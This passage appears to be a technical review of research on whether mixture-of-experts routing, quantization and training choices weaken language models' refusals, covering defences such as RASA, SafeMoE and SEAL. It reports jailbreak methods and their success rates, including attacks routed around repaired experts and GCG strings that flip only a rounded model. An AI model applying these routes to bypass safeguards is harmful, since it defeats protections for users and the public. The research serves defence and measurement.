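Developers could try to correct weak experts with more safety training, but the training may change the router instead. Suppose the router sends a jailbreak to expert A, which helps produce a harmful answer, while expert B would support a refusal. Training can lower the loss by changing A or by making the router send this jailbreak to B. If only the router changes, a different jailbreak that reaches A may still work. *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls this rerouting an alignment shortcut.

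Their alternative, RASA, trains the experts and the router in turn. It uses pairs of prompts that make the same harmful request. The model refuses one, which is worded plainly, and answers the other, which is a jailbreak. RASA selects the experts that run more often for the jailbreaks and trains only those to refuse, with the router frozen. It then freezes the experts and trains the router to route each jailbreak more like the plain request.

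To look for the shortcut, Liang and colleagues recorded which experts the original OLMoE used for each jailbreak, then made the trained models use those experts while reading the prompt. The table shows the share of harmless answers for three kinds of jailbreak.

| Jailbreak | Original model | Ordinary training | Ordinary training, original routing | RASA | RASA, original routing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
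| FlipAttack | 47% | 99% | 61% | 100% | 94% |
| DeepInception | 10% | 100% | 54% | 100% | 96% |
| Persuasion | 24% | 100% | 55% | 100% | 96% |

With the original routing restored, the model kept between a quarter and a half of the improvement from ordinary training. The training had therefore repaired some experts, but much of the improvement depended on the new routing.

The test favours RASA. Ordinary training adjusts the router and the experts together, so restoring the old routing creates a combination that the model never trained with. RASA trains its experts under frozen routing and changes the router only slightly afterwards. A separate test, of one attack on one model, still suggests that the weakness is real. The attack was designed to avoid the repaired experts, and it succeeded 85% of the time against the original OLMoE, 60% after ordinary training and 12% after RASA.

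Liang and colleagues also checked that RASA had trained the right experts. Restoring the original parameters of the selected experts cut the share of harmless answers from 100% to 31%, while restoring those of an equal number of random experts cut it only to 92%. However, RASA selected 10–15% of the experts in each layer, or about 100 to 150 of OLMoE's 1,024, far more than a few.

The selected experts also don't match those in other studies. In OLMoE, 86–96% of RASA's selections during training were in the first four of 16 layers. Siddiky and colleagues found their sensitive experts about two thirds of the way through the network, on average across five models. The methods are designed to find different things, so there may be no single set of "safety experts" for a developer to protect.

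RASA protects best against the jailbreaks it trains on. When Liang and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B-A3B on DeepInception alone, the model gave harmless answers to every DeepInception prompt but to only 2% of FlipAttack prompts. Training on all three kinds of jailbreak protected the model against them, but it then refused 24% of harmless requests, up from 5%. Ordinary training led to refusals of 50–97% of harmless requests. Attackers who adapted over several turns of conversation still succeeded about half the time against a version of RASA made for conversations.

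### Keeping the routing stable during fine-tuning

Further training can also change the routing when nobody intends it to. Kim, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Defending MoE LLMs Against Harmful Fine-Tuning via Safety Routing Alignment*, measured this with a KL divergence, as in distillation, but between the router's weights before and after fine-tuning, at the last token of a harmful request:

drift = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ ÷ qᵢ)

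Here pᵢ is the weight of expert i in the original model and qᵢ is its weight after fine-tuning. If three experts' weights change from 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 to 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, the drift is 0.18.

Drift and harmful answers increased together during fine-tuning in all three models examined. Both rose even when the fine-tuning data were harmless, though less than with harmful data. This correlation can't show that drift causes the harmful answers, because almost anything that changes steadily during training would also correlate with them.

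Their defence, SafeMoE, is a better test because it acts on the drift directly. At regular intervals during fine-tuning, it adds a penalty for drift, measured on 100 harmful requests. In the table, the first three models trained on 5,000 conversation summaries mixed with 500 harmful examples, and the other five on 500 harmful examples only. The figures are the share of 100 harmful requests that got an unsafe answer.

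| Model | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | With SafeMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | 0% | 62% | 5% |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 3% | 49% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 0% | 70% | 1% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 2% | 84% | 7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1% | 67% | 4% |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | 2% | 83% | 2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 7% | 79% | 3% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 7% | 78% | 8% |

SafeMoE increased training time by about 2% and lowered accuracy on the new task by roughly 1%. With four defences designed for dense models, 13–46% of OLMoE's answers in the same test were unsafe. SafeMoE worked less well when OLMoE was trained to write database queries, and 17% of its answers were unsafe.

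These results are good evidence that the penalty preserves refusal, but they don't prove that routing alone is responsible. The weights the router assigns to experts in each layer depend on what the earlier layers compute. Keeping those weights stable for harmful requests may therefore also preserve how the model represents the requests, which would help a dense model too. The defence is useful only to someone who wants to keep the model safe, such as a company that fine-tunes models for customers, because a person who has downloaded the model's parameters can fine-tune it without the penalty.

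### Training the experts that always run

Shared experts process every token, so no change in routing can bypass them. To strengthen refusal, *SEAL* (Meng, Hindriks and colleagues, 2026) adds trainable parameters to these experts and freezes the rest of the model. It trains the added parameters, which equal 0.06–0.25% of the model, on 41,251 pairs of answers in which people had marked one as safer.

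The table shows attack success rates before and after SEAL. For the last column, the researchers also disabled parts of the routed experts that respond strongly to harmful prompts, and reported the worst result from several versions of this test.

| Model | Plain harmful requests | Jailbreaks | Plain requests, routed experts damaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 27.5% → 15.6% | 66.4% → 57.5% | 39.4% → 14.8% |
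| DeepSeek-MoE-16B | 61.3% → 8.5% | 70.1% → 46.8% | 74.2% → 13.8% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 20.7% → 2.4% | 53.6% → 33.8% | 48.0% → 25.5% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 5.8% → 1.1% | 31.9% → 24.0% | 5.9% → 13.2% |

SEAL greatly improved refusal of plain requests in most of the models and lowered average capability by less than one point. It helped much less against jailbreaks, which still succeeded 24–58% of the time.

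In DeepSeek-MoE-16B, training only the shared experts protected the model even when the routed ones were damaged. In Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, the same training made the damage worse. Meng and colleagues think refusal in this model depends mostly on the routed experts, and that its shared expert, about a tenth as wide as the one in Qwen1.5-MoE, is too small to compensate. They also suggest the training may have disturbed the routed experts' contribution. They didn't test either explanation by varying the size of the shared expert.

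The researchers compared training the shared expert with training routed experts in Qwen1.5-MoE, using a variant of SEAL that also protects the parts of the shared expert already involved in safety. Training the shared expert reduced the success rate of plain harmful requests from 27.5% to 13.1%, while training a similar number of parameters in routed experts reduced it only to 22.2%. Training both reduced it to 8.2% but worked less well against jailbreaks than training the shared expert alone. The researchers chose the routed experts by how strongly they responded to harmful prompts, so a better choice might have narrowed the gap between routed and shared experts.

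SEAL needs a model with shared experts, which rules out Mixtral and Qwen3-30B-A3B.

### Putting dangerous knowledge in removable experts

A developer can also deliberately concentrate hazardous knowledge in particular experts and then remove them, using a method described in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026). In Qwen3.5, the method cut the score on a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology from 83.2% to 32.4%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. The MMLU score fell from 82.4% to 77.2%, so the removed experts also held some useful knowledge.

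RMU, an existing method that trains a model to lose the knowledge without removing experts, left Qwen3.5 at 44.1% on the biology test but didn't lower its MMLU score. In Google's Gemma 4, RMU did better than expert removal on both tests. With either method, the protection doesn't depend on refusal, because a jailbreak can't extract knowledge that the model no longer has.

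## Does lower precision weaken a model's refusals?

Rounding a finished model to 4 bits can lower its refusal rate, raise it or barely change it, depending on the model and the rounding method. Rounding to 8 bits usually has little effect on the overall rate.

Nearly all of this evidence concerns post-training quantization. We can't infer from it whether pretraining in FP8 or a 4-bit format affects refusal, because a model trained in low precision can adjust to the rounding errors as it learns.

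### Why refusal can change when accuracy doesn't

The first few tokens of a reply largely determine whether a model refuses, so a small rounding error can change the outcome. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.51 to "I", the start of "I can't help with that", and 0.49 to "Sure". If the software always picks the most probable token, the model refuses. A rounding error that shifts the probabilities to 0.49 and 0.51 makes it start with "Sure" and comply instead. The loss hardly changes, because the probabilities moved by only 0.02. Accuracy on exam questions also changes little if the right answers lead by a wider margin.

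*The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (2026) found this pattern in one of the five models it tested. Qwen2.5-7B kept its accuracy on multiple-choice questions better than any of the others, but rounding to 4 bits cut its refusal rate on harmful medical requests from 37.3% to 30.7%. Refusal rates differed much more between models, ranging from 10.2% to 74.9% before any rounding. The study attributes this range mainly to how developers had trained the models to follow instructions.

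### A controlled test of 4-bit rounding

Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, compared three small chat models with 8-bit and 4-bit versions of themselves. Two came from Alibaba (Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen3-4B) and one from Meta (Llama-3.2-3B). The study used two settings:

- In the forced start, the model received one of 562 harmful requests and the first eight tokens of a compliant reply, which it had to continue. The eight tokens came from a copy of the same model with its refusal direction removed.
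- In the free start, the model received one of 400 jailbreak prompts and began the reply itself.

Another language model judged whether each reply did what the request asked.

The 8-bit versions served as a control. They predicted ordinary text almost exactly as well as the originals, but only 7–35% of their forced-start replies matched the originals' replies token for token. The judge's verdict changed on 3–10% of requests. The changes in each direction nearly cancelled out, so the rate of harmful replies moved by at most 1.2 percentage points, which could be chance. A single reply that turns harmful after rounding is therefore weak evidence that rounding damaged the model's safety training.

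Kaya handled this with paired tests, which look only at the requests where the two versions got different verdicts. If rounding had no net effect, these requests should split about evenly. In the forced start, the 4-bit Qwen2.5-3B alone gave a harmful reply to 68 requests and the original alone to 33. This raised the rate from 18.0% to 24.2%, a change unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.002 after correction for multiple tests). In the free start, the original Llama-3.2-3B alone complied with 54 prompts and the 4-bit version alone with 13, so the rate fell from 45.0% to 34.8%.

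The table shows the change in compliance, in percentage points. Only the 6.2-point rise and the 10.3-point fall were statistically significant.

| Model | Forced start, 8 bits | Forced start, 4 bits | Free start, 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | +0.7 | +6.2 | −2.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −1.2 | 0.0 | −10.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | −1.2 | −1.6 | +3.8 |

The 4-bit version of Llama-3.2-3B also refused 15.2% of harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, up from 9.5%, while its refusals of plain harmless requests stayed about the same. The model seems to have become more likely to refuse any request worded like a jailbreak, and it did not get better at recognising harm.

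The size of Qwen2.5-3B's shift is less certain than its direction. Kaya also labelled 800 forced-start replies by hand, without knowing which version had written them, and found a rise of 19.4 points, with a 95% interval of 6 to 33. Kaya's labels differed from the judge's mostly on replies that reached the 128-token limit. Many of these had only just begun to comply, and the judge tended to count a reply as harmful only if it already contained harmful content.

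### Why the pattern of the rounding error matters

Rounding to 4 bits changes almost every parameter a little. Any change of that size might affect refusal, or the effect might depend on which parameters go up and which go down. To find out which, Kaya built versions of the models with altered copies of the rounding error.

Suppose rounding turns three parameters, 0.22, −0.43 and 0.09, into 0.20, −0.40 and 0.10. The errors are −0.02, +0.03 and +0.01. Reversing their signs gives parameters of 0.24, −0.46 and 0.08. Shuffling the errors among the parameters might give 0.25, −0.42 and 0.07. Both versions are as far from the original as the rounded one, but neither is what the rounding software would produce. Other versions added random noise of the same overall size as the rounding error, or used the real error at half or twice its size.

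| Change to the parameters | Qwen2.5-3B, forced start | Llama-3.2-3B, free start |
|---|---|---|
| Real 4-bit rounding | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| Error reversed | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| Error shuffled, three versions | +2.7, −1.8, +0.9 | −7.3, −1.0, −6.0 |
| Random noise, three versions | +2.0, +1.1, −2.5 | +6.5, +0.3, +0.8 |
| Half the error | +2.7 | −5.8 |
| Twice the error | +10.7 | −17.8 |

The shuffled and random versions shifted the models in both directions, by an average of +0.4 points for Qwen2.5-3B and −1.1 for Llama-3.2-3B. If only the size of the error mattered, they should have shifted each model about as far as real rounding did, and in the same direction. Reversing the error reversed the shift, and larger errors produced larger shifts.

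The evidence is stronger for Qwen2.5-3B than for Llama-3.2-3B. Llama's three shuffled versions averaged −4.8 points, nearly half the shift from the real rounding, so part of its change may occur because it generally refuses more when its parameters are disturbed. The shifts in the reversed versions also weren't statistically significant on their own, although each clearly differed from the shift from the real rounding.

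These changes can be hard to see in the loss. Applying half the rounding error to Llama-3.2-3B raised its loss on ordinary replies by only 0.005, from 0.203, but lowered its compliance with jailbreaks by 5.8 points. In Qwen2.5-3B, MXFP4 raised the loss more than the standard 4-bit format did, but the rate of harmful forced-start replies fell by only 0.7 points.

The number of bits isn't a reliable guide either. Two versions of Qwen2.5-3B used 5 bits per parameter, counting the scales. The one made with the software MLX gave harmful forced-start replies 4.1 points more often than the original. The other used Q4_K_M, a popular format for running models on personal computers, and gave them 1.2 points less often, a difference that could be chance. AWQ, a method that rescales parts of each layer before rounding, reproduced most of Qwen2.5-3B's shift but not Llama-3.2-3B's.

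Kaya also measured how far each version moved a model's internal state along its refusal direction. The 4-bit Qwen2.5-3B moved away from refusal, consistent with its behaviour. But a version with random noise moved almost as far without a significant change in behaviour, so this measurement can't replace testing the model's replies.

### Larger losses and a repair

An earlier study, *Q-resafe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), reported much greater damage. It tested four quantization methods on Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-7B. Three of the methods also train the model further on data the user supplies. The table shows attack success rates for Llama-2-7B-Chat. AWQ had no further training, so the "harmless data" columns don't apply to it and its figures reflect the effect of rounding alone.

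| Method | Before | 8 bits, harmless data | 4 bits, harmless data | 4 bits, harmful data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWQ | 25.1% | 39.1% | 42.4% | not applicable |
| AQLM | 0.3% | 17.1% | 18.5% | 77.4% |
| LLM-QAT | 0.3% | 15.1% | 16.9% | 71.2% |
| QLoRA | 0.3% | 41.7% | 42.3% | 85.3% |

Chen, Zhang and colleagues tested AWQ with an attack that varies how the software samples tokens, so the fair comparison for its 42.4% rate is the original model's 25.1% under the same attack, not the 0.3% the original scored on plain requests.

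For the other three methods, rounding probably isn't the main cause of the damage. With evenly spaced values, 8-bit rounding errors are about 17 times smaller than 4-bit ones, but the 8-bit models were nearly as unsafe. The further training is a more likely cause, since even harmless data can weaken refusals. That can't explain the result for AWQ, which involves no further training but also did badly at 8 bits. AWQ's result conflicts with Kaya's 8-bit control, and *Q-resafe* doesn't explain why such small rounding errors would do so much damage.

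The study's repair method, also called Q-resafe, collects answers to the same prompts from the original and the rounded model, then trains the rounded model to prefer the original's answers. To limit side effects, it updates only the parameters that score highest on importance, calculated as a parameter's size multiplied by its gradient.

Q-resafe cut the attack success rate of the 4-bit Llama-2-7B-Chat from about 42% to 1.8% in 1.2 GPU-hours, which required updating 60% of the parameters. Updating 20% left the rate at 13.9%, so the damage wasn't confined to a small group of parameters. In a separate comparison on a QLoRA model, ordinary preference training reached the same 2.4% as Q-resafe but took 3.8 hours instead of 1.2, so the main advantage of selecting parameters was speed.

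Chen, Zhang and colleagues kept the most important parameters of the AWQ model in 16 bits and did no further training. This brought the attack success rate back to 25.0%, almost the same as the original model's. If they used their default of keeping 60% of parameters in 16 bits, the model would average 11.2 bits per parameter and lose most of the memory saving.

### Opposite results within one model

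Agnihotri, Xu and Vath (2026) found in *Jagged Robustness* that safety, honesty and usefulness don't change together when a model's parameters are rounded. They tested Qwen3-4B on 300 prompts from each of four collections. INT8 and INT4 store parameters as 8-bit and 4-bit whole numbers.

| Measure | Original | INT8 | AWQ | INT4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests fulfilled | 14.7% | 13.3% | 11.0% | 19.0% |
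| Deceptive requests fulfilled | 42.7% | 47.0% | 45.3% | 53.7% |
| Explicit instructions followed | 83.3% | 80.3% | 77.7% | 82.3% |
| Everyday requests answered well | 66.0% | 62.7% | 62.3% | 57.7% |

The model fulfilled fewer harmful requests with AWQ and more with INT4. But each figure comes from a single run, and with 300 prompts, a difference of about 6 points from the original model's rate of fulfilling them could be chance. The 11-point rise in deception with INT4 is less likely to be chance. The rise in harmful compliance with INT4 may also be real, because Kaya found a 3.8-point increase on the same set of harmful requests, SORRY-Bench, with a 4-bit version of another Qwen3-4B release.

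An attacker can also look for inputs that affect only the rounded model. Agnihotri and colleagues adapted GCG to search for a single 20-token string that makes the INT4 version begin a compliant reply while the original doesn't. They optimised it on 24 requests and tested it on 426 others.

The string made many INT4 replies sound compliant without giving the harmful content. In a sample of 64 requests, the number of INT4 replies that opened with "Sure" rose from 2 to 37. Measured by a check for refusal phrases, the INT4 version's compliance rose from 46.2% to 80.1%. When a language model judged the content, the INT4 version's compliance rose only from 44.1% to 46.2%, while the original model's fell from 35.9% to 32.6%.

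### A large model that kept its refusals

Lower precision may weaken refusals less in large models, although the main evidence comes from one company's tests of its own model. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an MoE model with 501 billion total and 23 billion active parameters. The company trained Beam mainly in BF16 and rounded it afterwards, so its results are another test of post-training quantization.

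| Measure | BF16 | FP8 | NVFP4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused or redirected | 88.9% | 89.7% | 88.5% |
| Harmless requests answered | 81.5% | 81.6% | 82.1% |

The test ran 1,500 human-written conversations, about half adversarial, three times each. It covered 15 kinds of harm, from fraud to biological weapons. The largest change in any category was a 3.3-point fall for illegal activities with NVFP4. The test also included harmless requests, so we can rule out that the rounded models kept their refusal rates by refusing everything more often.

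Beam's NVFP4 version is a mild form of 4-bit rounding. Reflection AI rounded only the experts and kept attention in BF16 and the router in 32 bits. It also chose each layer's scales to minimise the error in that layer's output, using 1,000 long recordings of the model at work. The report includes no test of which of these choices preserved the model's refusals, or whether the model's size did. Reflection AI also rounded attention in the FP8 version, which showed no loss.

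Individual replies must still have changed. On held-out text, the NVFP4 and BF16 versions had the same most probable next token 96.8% of the time. If the mismatches were independent, about 96% of 100-token passages would contain at least one. The averages stayed steady, so these changes had little net effect on refusal, but the two versions may not refuse the same requests.

### Rounded models that write code

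Fang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Smaller = Weaker?*, measured the older kind of robustness, accuracy on altered inputs. They asked 12 models with 350 million to 33 billion parameters to write short programs, then altered the instructions by capitalising random letters, swapping in synonyms, or translating the text into German and back. The score compares how much accuracy each version lost:

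relative robustness = original model's loss of accuracy ÷ rounded model's loss of accuracy

If the altered instructions lower the original model's performance by 10 points and the rounded model's by 8, the score is 1.25, and the rounded model counts as more robust.

The rounded model was more robust in 65 of 126 comparisons (51.6%) and the original in 54 (42.9%), with no difference in the rest. Fang and colleagues conclude that quantization can make models more robust, but chance could easily produce this split. Many scores also depend on a handful of programs, since one of the collections has only 164 problems. The results are good evidence against a large general loss of robustness, but weak evidence for a gain. They also have little bearing on refusal, because the models were never asked for anything harmful.

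### Why audits disagree

If Kaya is right that the specific rounding error matters, two careful audits of the same model can reach opposite conclusions because they tested different 4-bit versions. Kaya cites an audit by Kadadekar in which some rounding methods changed refusal rates by up to 57 points, while Q4_K_M never changed them by more than 3. Kharinaev and colleagues audited 66 rounded versions and found no method that was consistently the safest.

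The way researchers detect refusals can also make the refusal rate appear to change when it hasn't. Suppose a model refuses 80% of harmful requests both before and after rounding, but phrases its refusals differently afterwards. If a list of refusal phrases catches 90% of the old refusals and 80% of the new ones, the measured rate falls from 72% to 64%.

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models*, looked for such errors in eight chat models with fewer than 2 billion parameters. Their first phrase list detected only a third of the refusals in a human-labelled sample. It missed refusals with curly apostrophes and those that came after a long introduction, and the researchers had deliberately included extra examples of both in the sample. With a corrected list, refusals fell by an average of 4.7 points after 4-bit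 rounding, or 3.6 points after adjusting for the remaining errors. Harmful answers rose by only 2.6 points, because some replies were neither refusals nor harmful.

These very small models tended to become less safe. With the corrected list, four of the eight refused significantly less at 4 bits, one of them by 18.5 points, and none refused significantly more. At 8 bits, only one changed significantly, and it refused more.

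Abbas and colleagues also found that a model run with LLM.int8(), a common 8-bit method, can answer the same prompt differently depending on which other prompts the chip processes at the same time. In six models, rearranging the prompts changed 0.57 to 1.19 times as many multiple-choice answers as rounding from 16 to 8 bits did. Auditors who compare individual 8-bit answers without controlling for which prompts are processed together could wrongly attribute these changes to rounding.

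A badly damaged model can look unsafe when it has mostly become incoherent. When Agnihotri and colleagues rounded Qwen3-1.7B to INT4, harmful compliance rose from 56.7% to 77.6%, but the share of replies stuck in repetition also rose from 3% to 42%, and the model's success rate on a programming test fell from 41.5% to 9.2%. Measured compliance also depends on the judge and prompts. The unrounded Qwen3-4B fulfilled 14.7% of SORRY-Bench requests in their benchmark test and 35.9% in their attack experiment, which used a different judge and set-up.

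*Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) rounded the cache of keys and values that a model stores while generating text, but not the model's parameters. Most models' refusal rates barely changed at 4 bits but fell sharply at 2 bits. Gemma-2-9B's rate, for example, fell from 99.0% to 98.8% at 4 bits and to 8.1% at 2 bits. Mixtral's overall rate stayed at 72.7% with a 4-bit cache, but the model complied with 10.6% of the requests it had previously refused (about 40). It must have begun to refuse about as many others, so an audit that reported only the overall rate would have found no change.

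### Models pretrained in low precision

A search found no tests comparing refusals or jailbreak resistance between models pretrained in FP8 or a 4-bit format and matching BF16 models. Suitable pairs exist, such as the NVFP4 and BF16 models that Agrusa and colleagues pretrained, but both models in a pair would need the same safety training before anyone could compare their refusals.

A single pair of runs wouldn't be enough, because two pretraining runs can differ in their weaknesses even at the same precision. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, 2026) made 150 models with 1 billion parameters each by varying the pretraining data and the random seeds, which set a run's random choices. All the models had the same safety training apart from the seed. They then compared how often each pair of models failed to refuse each jailbreak prompt.

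| What differed between the two models | Correlation of non-refusal rates |
|---|---|
| Post-training seed only | 0.984 |
| Pretraining seed | 0.811 |
| Pretraining data | 0.779 |

Changing the pretraining seed altered which jailbreaks worked almost as much as changing the data did. An FP8 model and its BF16 counterpart could therefore be vulnerable to different jailbreaks even if precision had no effect on safety. Researchers would need several pretraining runs in each precision to check whether models trained in different precisions differ more than models trained in the same one.

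Six runs of a 1-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens each would cost about $6,000 at the training speed and chip rental price assumed for DeepSeek-V3. Runs this short might miss some problems, since one of Agrusa and colleagues' 4-bit models trained normally for 300 billion tokens before it failed.

Low-precision pretraining may weaken refusals less than rounding the parameters after training does. Safety training comes after pretraining, so it starts from the parameters the low-precision run produced and can correct for their quirks. If the developer then releases the model in the precision used for safety training, no new rounding error disturbs the refusals the model has learned. This is an inference from the order of the steps, and nobody appears to have tested it.

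### Safety training with rounding in place

The same reasoning applies to quantization-aware training, which DeepSeek and Moonshot AI use during post-training. If rounding changes a model's first token from "I" to "Sure" on a harmful request, safety training can correct the mistake when rounding is already in place, but not when the developer rounds afterward.

It is also an inference that safety training protects refusal better when done with rounding in place. Kaya didn't test models made with quantization-aware training, and the study that did, by Chen, Zhang and colleagues, gives only indirect support. In their experiments, LLM-QAT, a form of quantization-aware training, raised Llama-2-7B-Chat's attack success rate from 0.3% to 16.9% at 4 bits. Its training data were ordinary conversations, so the loss did little to preserve the model's refusals. When the researchers then trained the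 rounded model to prefer the original's answers, the rate fell to about 1.5%. Training can evidently restore refusal in a rounded model if the data reward it.

A direct test would give two copies of a model the same safety training, rounding one during training and the other only afterwards, and compare their refusals. Any protection from rounding during training would probably apply only to the format used. A user who converts the released model to another 4-bit format introduces new rounding errors that the safety training did not correct for.

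## Do cheaper training choices make later fine-tuning harder?

Some do, at least for ordinary fine-tuning. A small model pretrained for too long can end up worse after instruction training. Reinforcement learning on MoE models can collapse when the routing differs between generation and training. A model also tends to forget more if the developer switches optimizers after pretraining. The main experiments behind these findings measured mathematics, programming, instruction following and general knowledge, not refusal, so the evidence about safety training is indirect.

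### Small models pretrained for too long

Developers often train small models far past the compute-optimal number of tokens. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, examined how this affects later training. They took copies of OLMo-1B, an open model with about 1 billion parameters, from different points in its pretraining and fine-tuned each on the same conversations.

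After fine-tuning, the copy pretrained on 3 trillion tokens scored about 3% lower on AlpacaEval, a test of following instructions, and about 2% lower on ARC, a set of science questions, than the copy pretrained on 2.3 trillion. Overall, it did no better than a copy pretrained on 1.5 trillion. The last 700 billion tokens, which took 30% more compute, made the fine-tuned model worse, even though copies with more pretraining had always been better before fine-tuning.

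Springer and colleagues' explanation is that longer pretraining makes a model more sensitive to changes in its parameters. Suppose a model's loss is 3.00, 2.90 and 2.85 at three successive points in pretraining, and the same fine-tuning raises these losses by 0.02, 0.04 and 0.12. The losses after fine-tuning are 3.02, 2.94 and 2.97, so the model with the most pretraining no longer has the lowest loss.

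The OLMo-1B copies all came from one run in which the step size kept changing, so they differed in more than the number of tokens. To remove this difference, the researchers pretrained models with 15 to 90 million parameters on 4 to 128 billion tokens, reducing the step size to zero by the end of every run. They then added random noise of a fixed size to the parameters. The more tokens a model was pretrained on, the more the noise damaged it. Fine-tuning with a fixed step size had the same effect, and with larger steps, the damage began to outweigh the benefit of extra pretraining at a lower token count.

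For four of six tasks, very long pretraining eventually raised the 30-million-parameter model's loss on general web text after fine-tuning, even with the best step size for each task. For two of the six, it also raised the loss on the new task itself.

Springer and colleagues also proved that this happens in a simplified network with two linear layers, which learns the strongest patterns in its data first. Learning a pattern of strength σ removes an error of σ², but noise in the parameters adds an error of 2dγ²σ, where d is the network's width and γ is the size of the noise. If 2dγ² is 0.5, learning a pattern of strength 2 removes an error of 4 and adds 1. Learning a later pattern of strength 0.2 removes 0.04 and adds 0.1, so it makes the noisy network worse. In the same network, a penalty for moving away from the pretrained parameters delays the damage during fine-tuning but also makes the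 network learn the new task less well.

It is unclear how far this applies to larger models. The researchers saw no such decline in 7-billion-parameter models pretrained on up to 3 trillion tokens. But that is only about 430 tokens per parameter, whereas OLMo-1B began to decline at about 2,500, so the larger models may not have trained for long enough to show a decline. Qwen2.5-3B is well past that ratio, at about 6,500 tokens per parameter, but the ratio alone can't predict a decline because the turning point also depends on the fine-tuning.

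One possible remedy is to train the model to tolerate changes in its parameters. Geetika, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Orthogonalized Momentum Algorithms*, modified Muon to compute each gradient at slightly displaced parameters, which favours solutions where small changes do little harm. They tested this by rounding the parameters of Pythia-70M, a very small model, to 4 bits. Rounding raised perplexity (the exponential of the loss) by 10.96% after training with ordinary Muon and by 10.20% with their best version, which needs two gradients per step instead of one. Another version, which reduces computation by reusing the previous step's gradient, limited the rise to 10.55%. These gains are small, and the models were far smaller than any that companies release.

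OLMo-1B's fine-tuning included some safety data, since the conversations came from Anthropic-HH, a collection that people rated for helpfulness and harmlessness. But Springer and colleagues tested how well the model followed instructions and what it knew, so their results don't show whether longer pretraining made it worse at refusing harmful requests.

### How generation and training come to use different experts

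In reinforcement learning, developers usually generate answers with one program and update the parameters with another, because each program is built for speed at its own task. In an MoE model, the two can disagree about which experts to use:

1. The generating program writes an answer and records the probability it gave each token.
2. The training program runs the same answer through its own copy of the model to get its own probabilities and the gradients.
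3. Even with identical parameters, the programs may add numbers in a different order or round them differently, so the router's scores differ slightly.
4. Where two experts are nearly tied, the training program may pick a different one, which changes the layer's output.
5. The gradient then updates an expert that didn't help to write the token, and the two programs' probabilities for the token can be far apart.

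In *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured how often the program that trains a model and the program that generates its answers choose different experts. They generated answers to 2,048 mathematics problems with Qwen3-30B-A3B, then ran those answers through the training program. About 10% of the routing decisions differed, and 94% of tokens used a different expert in at least one layer. The KL divergence between the two programs' token probabilities was 0.0015, compared with 0.0006 for the dense Qwen3-8B. When they forced the training program to use the same experts as the generating program, the divergence fell to 0.00075. Routing therefore explains most of the difference in KL divergence between the two models.

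#### What this does to the importance ratio

The training program learns from answers that a slightly different version of the model wrote. To correct for this, it can weight each token by an importance ratio:

w = π_new ÷ μ_old = (π_old ÷ μ_old) × (π_new ÷ π_old)

Here μ is the generating program's probability for the token and π is the training program's. "Old" refers to the parameters used to write the answer and "new" to the current ones. *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (Zheng, Lin and colleagues, 2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, splits the ratio this way to separate two sources of error. The first factor measures the mismatch between the two programs, and the second measures staleness, or how much the model has changed since it wrote the answer.

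Before the first update, the old and new parameters are the same, so w should be 1. Suppose the generating program gave a token a probability of 0.50, but the training program uses a different expert and gives it 0.25, so w is 0.5. GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, originally used only the second factor, which is still 1. It would give this token twice the weight it should have, because the token appears in the answers twice as often as it would if the training program had generated them.

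Large mismatches also make the correction less accurate. The reward is for a whole answer, so the exact weight is the product of the ratios for all its tokens, which varies too widely to be usable. Developers instead weight each token by its own ratio. Zheng and colleagues show that this works as an approximation, replacing the product with 1 plus the sum of each ratio's difference from 1. For two tokens with ratios of 1.01, the exact product is 1.0201 and the approximation is 1.02. For two tokens with ratios of 2, the exact product is 4 and the approximation is 3.

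#### How training collapses

The mismatch can grow during training until the model starts getting worse. In one of Ma and colleagues' runs, which collapsed after 60 steps, the two programs' probabilities eventually differed by more than a factor of two for over 10% of tokens. *Router Drift Control* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar failure in an uncorrected run. The reward rose at first, then fell sharply after about 100 steps and became negative. Answers shrank from about 6,000 tokens to 2,000, while the gradients and the mismatch grew rapidly. A likely cause is a feedback loop in which bad updates increase the mismatch, which makes the next updates worse.

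### Replaying the routing or dropping answers

Ma and colleagues' remedy, Rollout Routing Replay, records which experts the generating program used for each token and makes the training program use the same ones. The training program still calculates the experts' weights from its own router scores, so the router can keep learning. Replay slowed training by 3.45%.

The table shows the best average score on four mathematics tests during runs of up to 180 steps. "Capped ratios" means truncated importance sampling, which uses the importance ratio to correct for the mismatch but caps the ratio at 2 so that no single token has too much influence.

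| Starting model | Updates per batch | No mismatch correction | Capped ratios | Replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned | 8 | 48.8 (collapsed at step 120) | not tested | 68.1 |
| Fine-tuned | 1 | 62.2 (collapsed at step 60) | 66.2 (collapsed at step 105) | 71.8 |
| Pretrained only | 1 | 61.7 (collapsed at step 105) | 69.2 | 70.7 |

None of the runs with replay collapsed. Replay also helped on programming tasks, raising the share of problems solved from 31.8% to 38.6%.

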